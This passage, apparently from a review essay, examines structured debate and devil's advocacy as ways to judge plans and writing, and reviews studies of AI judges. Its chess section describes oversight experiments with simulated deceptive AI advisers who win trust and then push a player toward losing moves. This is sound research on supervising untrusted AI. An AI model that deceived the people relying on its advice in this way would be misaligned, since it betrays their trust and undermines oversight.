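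Some of the disagreement arose because each expert had their own consistent standards. An AI judge that had seen nine of an expert's earlier scores for market size identified 67% of the ideas in that expert's top half. When it had seen nine scores from other experts instead, it identified 49%, about as many as guessing would. For innovativeness, however, the other experts' scores were more useful. In one example, the two kinds of AI judge described an idea for hospital-record software in similar terms, but one gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness and the other gave it 4. A debate about the software would have had little to correct, because the judges differed in how much novelty they required.

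### Organised disagreement

Management researchers have studied ways of building opposition into planning since 1969, when Richard Mason published a study of dialectical inquiry. In this method, one group proposes a plan, another builds a rival plan from opposing assumptions, and the two groups debate. Devil's advocacy is simpler because someone attacks the proposed plan without having to offer another.

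A devil's advocate at the Danish company might argue that competitors will match the low price within a month. A group using dialectical inquiry might start by assuming that parents care more about safety than price, and propose an expensive trailer for specialist shops. Richard Cosier regards proposing a rival plan as the fundamental difference between the methods, and suggests that people may be able to benefit from examining their assumptions without proposing one.

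In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared both methods with consensus, in which a group talks freely until it agrees. Groups of business students analysed a written case about a company. The groups using organised opposition worked roughly as follows:

1. Half the group wrote down its recommendations and the assumptions behind them.
2. The other half wrote a critique, or, in dialectical inquiry, opposing assumptions and a counterplan.
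3. The two halves argued until they could agree on a set of assumptions.
4. The whole group wrote a final recommendation.

Both methods produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decision. Acceptance matters because the people who lost the argument may have to carry out the plan.

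No company ever followed the recommendations, so the word "better" needs explaining. Chanin and Simko (1991) point out in *The Boundaries Extended* that judges rated the assumptions and the plans. The experiment therefore used one set of opinions about soundness to assess another. The ratings may well have been fair, but groups that had just defended their assumptions against opponents had practice in stating them persuasively, and judges might have rewarded that too.

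Chanin and Simko repeated the design with a computerised business game. The game could have supplied an objective score, but they instead compared how much the groups spent on factories and research. Groups using dialectical inquiry spent more, which the researchers took as a sign of better long-term planning, though higher spending doesn't necessarily mean higher profit. The study was also small, with only four student groups and two groups of managers for each method. Participants enjoyed organised opposition more than consensus, the reverse of the 1986 finding.

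In most other experiments, some opposition worked better than none, but the results differ on which kind works best. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) tested middle managers in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again led to better decisions than consensus did, but the managers accepted those decisions less. The two methods did not differ in decision quality. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a loosely defined planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry.

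Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, offer an explanation for the advantage of organised opposition over consensus. Groups with organised opposition produced better work than their average member had alone, while consensus groups did not. A group could meet this modest standard just by recognising and adopting its best member's plan, but recognising the best plan is much of what a board has to do.

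Charles Schwenk combined the laboratory results in a 1990 meta-analysis. Devil's advocacy worked better than the "expert approach", in which people received one recommendation and no criticism of it. Comparisons of dialectical inquiry with each of these methods were inconclusive. Some of these experiments didn't need judges. In Cosier's, for instance, people predicted a figure from several clues, and he could compare the prediction with the correct value. This makes the evidence for devil's advocacy more objective, but such tasks are also less like a decision about Canada.

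Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and found that case studies inside organisations supported dialectical inquiry, while experiments favoured devil's advocacy. He notes that real managers led the process in the case studies, whereas the experiments left leadership out. The experiments are still the safer guide to cause and effect, because a company that tries a method and likes the outcome seldom has a second company to compare itself with.

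Chanin and Simko propose, but did not test, a variation in which each group argues for the other group's plan, to make people less attached to their own. This resembles half of a side-swap test. It would force the Canadian plan's supporters to find the best reasons for the expensive trailer, but nobody would be arguing for what they believed.

### Critics who mean it

That may be a serious drawback. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which people considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant read comments supposedly written by the other members of the group, two of whom agreed with her that the sum should be low. In some groups, another member wanted a high sum. The researchers told participants either that this was the member's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the member to take that position.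 The researchers had written all the arguments beforehand, so the dissenter's were identical in both cases.

People then listed their thoughts about the case. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison of this sort, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of further support for what they already believed. The 2001 study measured the quantity and quality of people's solutions. It compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position and one known to agree with it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. Apparently the critic had to offer the criticism of her own accord as well as believe it.

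These results are a problem for any debate with assigned sides, because the judge knows that both advocates were told what to argue. A director could hear a strong attack on the Canadian plan, remember that the speaker had to make it, and end up more attached to the plan. But the people in these experiments had already taken a side that others shared, and an undecided judge has less to defend. Nemeth and colleagues also measured how well people came up with solutions, while a debate judge has to choose between two existing ones.

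Criticism can also have an effect without any argument. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) ran two competitions for medical research funding in which 369 experts scored proposals. Most then saw a range of scores that the researchers had invented but attributed to other reviewers, and could change their own.

Evaluators who saw scores lower than their own reduced theirs by an average of 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45, both relative to evaluators who saw scores similar to their own. Lane and colleagues conclude that experts give more weight to negative information. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, because evaluators who began with a very high score could only be shown lower ones and had more room to move down. Among those with middling scores, who could have been shown either, the changes were 0.63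 down and 0.56 up, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An analysis that compared each evaluator with themselves found a wider gap, but with more uncertainty.

One evaluator had scored a proposal 5, saw invented scores of 1 to 3, and lowered the score to 3, explaining that the applicants had not said how they would control for a major influence on gut bacteria. The objection may be valid, in which case the false scores were useful. But the evaluator raised it only after seeing them, and someone looking for faults in a rival proposal might have found one there too.

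Lane and colleagues think sharing scores may favour safe proposals with few faults over riskier ones that have more to offer. If the rival plan is to keep selling trailers in Denmark, a debate could likewise favour it over the Canadian plan, which has several obvious risks. Requiring the opponent to defend the rival plan, as in dialectical inquiry, would at least expose that plan to the same search for faults.

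### Team B

In 1976 the United States government held a contest of this kind over Soviet nuclear forces. The CIA and other agencies regularly estimated those forces, and critics such as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter had argued that past estimates of missile deployments were too low. George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, let outside experts study the same secret evidence and write competing assessments. The government's analysts became Team A and the outsiders Team B.

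Two of Team B's three panels examined technical questions about the accuracy of Soviet missiles and Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft. The third, led by Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, examined Soviet strategic objectives, and "Team B" usually refers to this panel. It accused the CIA of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. It concluded that those leaders were seeking superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

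The two sides met that November. Team B brought experienced officials such as Paul Nitze, who had negotiated with the Soviet Union on arms control, while the CIA sent mostly junior analysts. CIA participants later recalled being badly outmatched. Anyone who judged by that meeting would have had trouble separating the quality of Team B's case from the standing and skill of its presenters.

Several of the panel's claims now look wrong. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have about 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since 1976. The panel had also found no sign of a working Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have one that American intelligence had missed. An argument that can treat missing evidence as support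 is very hard for an opponent to answer, whether or not such a system existed.

Team A was also wrong. In a 1989 review, the CIA found that its forecasts from 1974 to 1986 had repeatedly overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. Team B argued that the CIA's estimate was too low, and nobody argued that it was too high. A judge who chose either team's estimate, or one between them, would therefore have overestimated the pace of modernisation.

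In a 1986 article, Pipes defended the exercise by arguing that his panel's job had been to assess what Soviet leaders wanted, not to count bombers, and that its account of their thinking was correct. Warsaw Pact war plans made public after the Cold War give that account some support, since they include heavy early use of nuclear weapons in Europe. Critics can answer that armies plan for wars their governments neither want nor expect to win. It is harder to establish leaders' intentions from documents than to count aircraft, and the two camps still disagree.

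Team B's members believed what they argued, which by Nemeth's results should have made them more useful than people playing a part. But the organisers had deliberately chosen people who took a more pessimistic view of Soviet intentions than the CIA did. In 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee criticised the panel as so one-sided that it could reach only one conclusion. The obvious remedy would have been to add another panel of people who thought the CIA's estimates were too high.

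### Chess with dishonest advisers

Judging a chess position is somewhat like judging a strategy. A player must weigh threats and weaknesses across the whole board, and a quiet move may matter only twenty moves later. But chess programs, known as engines, now play far better than any person and can score a move in seconds, so researchers can watch people argue about a plan and then check who was right.

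In late October 2023, a user of the forum LessWrong called Zane tried to set up such a test. According to Zane's *Lying to chess players for alignment* (2023), the idea came from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to know whether people could use advice from AI systems they could not trust. A weak player would face an opponent too strong for him, with help from three advisers stronger than either player. Two of the advisers would secretly be trying to make him lose.

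Advisers were not allowed to use a chess engine, because they were supposed to explain their own reasoning. They were also not allowed to settle a disagreement by playing the position out. Zane's reason for this second rule was that nobody can try out a real plan in another galaxy first to see whether it ends in disaster. The Danish company can't test its plan first either, unless it finds a smaller market that resembles Canada. One reader objected that the rule would be hard to enforce, because advisers who trade predictions ("then you move the queen here and win") are already partly playing the game.

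*Deception Chess* (2023), also by Zane, describes the first game. Zane estimated the rating of the player, Alex, at roughly 850. The computer opponent was rated about 1,250 and the advisers between 1,500 and 1,600. By the Elo formula, Alex would beat that computer about 9% of the time on his own, but he won with the advisers' help. He said he could tell he was making better moves than he would have made alone, and that judging a suggested move was much easier than thinking of one.

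Yet after the game, Alex put 70% on Aphyer, one of the two dishonest advisers, being the honest one. Aphyer had mostly given good advice to gain Alex's trust and betray it later, but the computer collapsed before he could. Zane, the honest adviser, had recommended a sound sacrifice near the end, but the others rejected it because it looked suspicious.

On move 21 Zane, the honest adviser, argued for an aggressive queen move. Aphyer, the dishonest adviser, also thought it was excellent, so he invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, and Alex chose a safer move. An engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so Aphyer's lie had accidentally kept Alex from a blunder.

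Alex did well partly because he judged the moves rather than the people. A director could do the same with the Canadian plan by checking whether the budget adds up, whoever raised the point. It is harder to judge whether rivals will cut their prices, because the director has nothing comparable to a game board to examine.

One win is weak evidence, especially against a computer that gave away pawns for no reason. Zane organised only one more game, in which a beginner with much stronger advisers lost to a computer. The beginner was short of time and captured a rook on the advice of someone he was sure was lying, while the honest adviser insisted it was a terrible mistake. He had also misunderstood some of the notation and did not know there were two liars, so the loss is no better evidence than the win.

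In *AI debate*, Willis (2023) tried a version closer to formal debate. For each of two chess positions, he wrote the arguments of two imaginary AI advisers, one truthful and one deceptive. In the first position, three readers who explained their choice all preferred the deceptive adviser's move, including one rated 2,100. Willis conceded that the two moves were close in strength and that he had argued unpersuasively for the better one. One of the three readers found he could not check any line of play beyond about three moves, and felt he was left to choose the more convincing adviser.

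The second position had a clearer answer, and readers could question both advisers. One reader questioned them at length and decided, with 75% confidence, to trust the adviser who recommended pushing a pawn two squares. An engine scored that move at −2, meaning White would be about two pawns worse off. The other adviser's move, which pushed the same pawn one square, scored +2. The reader had asked many sensible questions, but none about the line of play that the deception depended on, and said afterwards that they would never have found the flaw in a real game. Willis thought that asking the truthful adviser about the deceptive one's main claims would have revealed the disagreement, though the reader would still have had to decide whom to believe.

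## AI advocates and critics as judges of writing

No test can settle a dispute about the quality of a piece of writing the way a chess engine can settle one about a move. Researchers have still had AI models argue over the quality of texts, mainly because human graders are slow and expensive. They check the models' verdicts against human ratings or signs of popularity.

### Greetings that people clicked on

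In the usual arrangement, one model makes the case for a text, another makes the case against it, and a third reads both and gives a score. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, built a longer version to judge Chinese greetings, such as New Year wishes or a message for someone having surgery:

1. A search tool finds similar greetings that many people have clicked on and copied, to serve as examples.
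2. One model lists the greeting's merits.
3. Another model lists its flaws.
4. A judge model weighs the two lists and labels the greeting good or bad, with a reason.
5. A reviewer model checks that reasoning and overturns the label if it finds clear grounds.

The two sides never answer each other. One greeting included the wish that an operation would be as gentle as a spring breeze. The first model praised the comparison as poetic, and the second complained that it trivialized surgery. Both models based their arguments on the same words, just as the two advocates both quoted page 143.

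The researchers tested the system on 2,000 greetings, half of them popular and half not, and it gave the expected label 87.6% of the time. Those labels came from clicks and copying, so the figure measures how well the system predicts popularity. People may copy a greeting because it is short or suits any occasion. The examples in the first step were also popular greetings, which probably helped the system predict the labels. However, the system agreed with trained human evaluators on 80 to 87% of greetings written by several AI models, so its judgments seem to reflect more than popularity.

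Wei and colleagues removed the steps one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They also tested a single judge whose instructions they had refined through repeated trials.

| Version | Labels matched |
|---|---|
| Full system | 87.60% |
| Without the list of merits | 53.65% |
| Without the list of flaws | 50.05% |
| Without the reviewer | 76.40% |
| Single judge with refined instructions | 85.50% |

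The system did little better than guessing when either side of the debate was missing. These results mainly show how easily one side could sway the system. Given only flaws, it approved 7.4% of the popular greetings. Given only merits, it approved all 1,000 popular greetings and, by calculation from the published figures, 999 of the 1,000 unpopular ones. Wei and colleagues instead conclude from these results that the debate is the cornerstone of the system.

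The researchers never removed both lists at once, which would have shown whether the judge needed a debate at all. The closest comparison is the single judge, which scored within about two points of the full system and nine points above the version without a reviewer. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the debate either, because the researchers had used labelled greetings to refine the single judge's instructions.

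### Essays about patience and laughter

*MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of school essays, comes closer to testing debate by itself. It used two sets of stories, one by seventh-graders about patience and one by tenth-graders about laughter. Human raters had scored each story on qualities such as ideas, organisation and conventions (spelling, punctuation and grammar).

For each quality, an advocate model describes the essay's strengths, and a skeptic model then replies by describing the essay's weaknesses. Neither may suggest a score. A judge model reads the exchange and the scoring guide and chooses a number. In the full version, the judge also sees other essays that people have already scored, one for each possible score where available.

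In one essay, a student describes a horse that will not stand still. The advocate cites the student's failed attempts to train the horse as a sign that the theme is well developed. The skeptic cites the same attempts but argues that the essay is about the horse's impatience, with little about the student's patience. The judge largely accepts the skeptic's account and gives the essay a 2 for ideas.

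The researchers measured agreement with the human scores using a version of kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones. The table shows their published results, averaged over the ten combinations of quality and essay set.

| | Without scored examples | With scored examples |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees no debate | 0.385 | 0.477 |
| Judge sees a debate | 0.419 | 0.524 |

Debate raised agreement by 0.03 to 0.05 on average, while giving the judge scored examples raised it by about 0.10. Keramati and colleagues think debate helps most with higher-level qualities. Organisation is the clearest whole-work quality on their list, and the evidence that debate helps with it is mixed. When the judge had scored examples, adding a debate raised agreement on organisation from 0.47 to 0.64 for the stories about patience but lowered it from 0.49 to 0.47 for those about laughter.

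Debate was more useful for essays at either end of the scale, which AI judges tend to score too close to the middle. For stories about patience that at least one human rater had given the lowest or highest possible score, debate increased the share of AI scores within a point of that extreme. The share rose from 42% to 58% without scored examples and from 75% to 80% with them.

Debate may not account for all of these gains. The paper describes the version without debate or examples in two ways, once as one judge for each quality and once as several judges whose scores are averaged, so it is unclear how much computation that version used. The researchers also ran each version only once. They compared the versions using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and reported no matching test of whether debate helped the stronger GPT-5.

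The full system agreed with the average of the human scores at 0.52, and two human raters agreed with each other at about 0.55 on average. The two figures are close, but the comparison favors the system because the average human score is a steadier target than one rater's score.

### When the judge follows the skeptic

Keramati and colleagues also examined 173 serious errors, in which the human raters were within a point of each other but the system's score was more than a point from their average. In about a third of these, the judge adopted a debater's framing without checking it against the essay. In another 17.5%, it accepted an unfounded claim. For example, it criticised one story as disjointed even though the story had a clear ending and marked its sequence with phrases such as "The next day".

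The system's score was too low in 146 of the 173 cases. Some of these low scores were unrelated to debate. The essays contained placeholders such as "@PERSON" in place of real names, and the system often treated them as the student's mistakes. The analysis covered only failures, so it does not show how often a debate prevented an error.

A second round of argument lowered agreement on eight of the ten combinations of quality and essay set. Agreement on organisation fell from 0.64 to 0.24 in one set and from 0.47 to 0.20 in the other. When the judge read only the skeptic's side, agreement after one round was at most 0.14. Like the judge of greetings, this judge gave too much weight to an advocate's argument when it read only one side.

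The system asks both debaters to support their claims with excerpts or details from the essay. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, had another AI model grade arguments of this kind, and it gave 93.1% of them the top mark for citing specific passages. Even so, advocates often presented weak evidence as strong, and some described features the essay did not have. Since nearly all the arguments cite passages, a judge learns little from seeing that one does.

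The judge in the essay system also receives a confidence score for each debater, usually based on the probability that the model assigned to the first word or word fragment of its argument. The later study tested many such measures. For the stories about patience, the best measure correlated at 0.38 with the graded quality of advocates' arguments and at 0.21 with that of skeptics'. Confidence is therefore a weak guide to the quality of an argument and an even weaker guide to the quality of an essay.

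### Discussion compared with voting

In ChatEval, a system from 2023, several AI models discussed a text before scoring it. Keramati and colleagues report that this method matched human judgements better than a single score did. In their paper on confidence, they describe the evidence on such elaborate methods as mixed, and cite research in which the gains depended heavily on the model and the data.

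*CLIN*, the study of short Persian literary texts, compares discussion with voting. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 200 texts, many only a sentence long. In one version, a majority vote decided each score. In the other, the models read one another's assessments and could revise their own scores, though none was assigned a side.

The table shows how well each method's ranking of the texts matched the average human ranking. Because the human ratings were noisy, even a perfect judge would not reach a correlation of 1. The last column gives an estimate of the highest correlation such a judge could reach, calculated as the square root of the human ratings' reliability.

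| Quality | Majority vote | Discussion | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Fluency (number of ideas) | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Elaboration | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Emotion | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Overall creativity | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Attractiveness | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.63 |

Discussion did slightly better on five of the six qualities, but with 200 texts the differences could easily be due to chance. Neither method came close to the ceiling on attractiveness, so noise in the human ratings cannot fully explain their scores there. On elaboration, a much simpler method beat both: counting the different words in a text, excluding very common ones, gave a correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings.

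Small changes in a question's wording could affect scores more than discussion did. When the researchers reworded their questions without changing the criteria, Claude's new fluency scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with its old ones. A debate could therefore change a score just because the debaters describe the criterion in different words.

### Judges with the same taste

In some of these systems, the advocates and the judge are copies of one model, and even different models may have learned similar preferences. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did not test debate, but its results show why shared preferences are a problem. In the study, 105 people with experience of writing AI papers compared drafts of literature reviews, which summarise the research on a topic. They did not know which drafts were written by people and which by AI systems.

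The researchers then gave 500 of the comparisons to an AI judge, Qwen3-235B, and measured how often a second AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with it.

| Question about the drafts | Two experts agree | Two AI judges agree | AI judge matches experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which covers the literature better? | 83% | 78% | 59% |
| Which supports its claims better? | 56% | 75% | 55% |
| Which has the better structure? | 64% | 75% | 60% |
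| Which suggests better research? | 56% | 74% | 62% |
| Which is more useful overall? | 86% | 75% | 61% |

The last column somewhat exaggerates the mismatch. When experts called a pair equally good or equally bad, the AI judge got half a point whatever it chose, which pulls its score towards 50%. The experts hardly agreed with one another on claim support and research suggestions either.

The rankings are stronger evidence. Experts ranked the human drafts first on overall usefulness, and AI systems won only 23% of the decisive comparisons against them. Qwen3-235B ranked GPT-5.2 first and the human drafts eighth out of ten. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI judges share a preference for fluent, well-formatted prose and give too little weight to the quality of the ideas.

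An opponent in a debate could point out that a polished draft is shallow. That would help if the judge had missed the fault, but less if the judge had noticed it and gave polish more weight. An opponent that shares the judge's preference for polish might also miss the fault, and adding more models would not remove a preference they all share.

Zhao and colleagues had more success when they showed the judge earlier comparisons with the experts' choices, along with research suggestions from human drafts. The correlation between the AI and expert rankings for overall usefulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Zhao and colleagues warn that a judge trained on experts' preferences may also favour fashionable topics and familiar styles. Examples do not always help, as showing GPT-4.1 rated examples of the Persian texts did not improve its judgements.

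### Whether debate makes writing more alike

A shared preference matters more when developers use AI verdicts to train AI writers, as Wei and colleagues did with their greetings, because writers trained on the same judge's verdicts may begin to sound alike. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which models use discussion to write a text rather than to judge one.

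Five copies of a model each drafted an answer to the same prompt, then read the others' drafts and revised their own over two rounds. A judge running on the same model then picked one answer. The researchers repeated this 15 times for each prompt and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning, on a scale from 1 (all identical) to 15 (completely different). They tested two models on four kinds of task, including creative writing, argumentative essays and scientific ideas.

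Ordinary discussion produced less variety than a single model writing alone in all eight combinations of model and task. Most of the drops were small. For creative writing, the variety score fell from 2.24 to 2.21 with one model and from 2.64 to 2.58 with the other. The largest drop was for scientific ideas, from 2.69 to 2.44. Discussion also raised the quality scores for creative writing by five or six points out of 100, but an AI judge gave those scores, so they may partly reflect preferences it shares with the models that did the writing.

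Nguyen and colleagues blame two tendencies. Copies given the same instructions drift towards a common answer, and minority ideas disappear when each copy reads all the others' drafts. But agreement within a group doesn't necessarily make different groups' answers more alike. If each group picked one member's first draft at random, the final answers would vary as much as drafts written alone. The lower scores suggest that separate groups tend to settle on similar answers.

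Giving each copy a different persona restored variety to at least the level of a model writing alone. Variety rose further when each copy had its own way of thinking, such as emotional or analytical, and read only the two drafts least like its own. With this second setup, the scores for creative writing were 2.68 and 2.98, and quality was about the same as in ordinary discussion. Assigning sides might likewise keep debaters from agreeing too soon, although this study did not test them as judges.

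### What an adequate test would need

None of these studies had AI models debate the merit of a long work. A greeting has few parts to weigh against one another, and even the tenth-graders' stories averaged just over 600 words. AI models also convey points about local patterns to each other more easily than points about the structure of a whole text, so success with a greeting may not carry over to a novel. A better test would use new or unpublished works, because a model may have been trained on reviews of a famous book. It would include works by both people and AI, to show whether debate corrects a preference for AI prose.

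The comparison should also give each method the same computation. In a debate, at least three models read the work, so one judge should be allowed to read it three times in separate sessions and average the scores. Suppose one reading has a correlation r with the experts' average score, and any two readings have a correlation c with each other. If the readings are equally good and their scores equally spread out, the average of k readings has a correlation with the experts of:

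r / √((1 + (k − 1)c)/k)

With r = 0.40 and c = 0.60, three readings raise the correlation to about 0.47 without any debate. A debate would have to beat 0.47 to show that the arguments helped. Another group of judges should write out the case for and against the work themselves before deciding. If they did as well as the judges who saw the debate, the benefit would come from considering both sides, and separate advocates would be unnecessary.

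Expert readers are the most expensive part of comparing two methods of judging writing. If the methods' ratings had correlations of 0.40 and 0.47 with the experts' ratings, and 0.70 with each other, researchers would need roughly 750 works to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and several experts would have to read each work.

Comparing works in pairs would save much of that reading. A single judge and a debate would each be used to choose the better work in many pairs. Experts would then read only the pairs on which the two methods disagreed, without knowing which method had chosen which work. With 100 such pairs, the experts would have to prefer the debate's choice in at least 61 for the result to be unlikely by chance. Each expert might still have to read 200 books, so long short stories may be more practical than novels.
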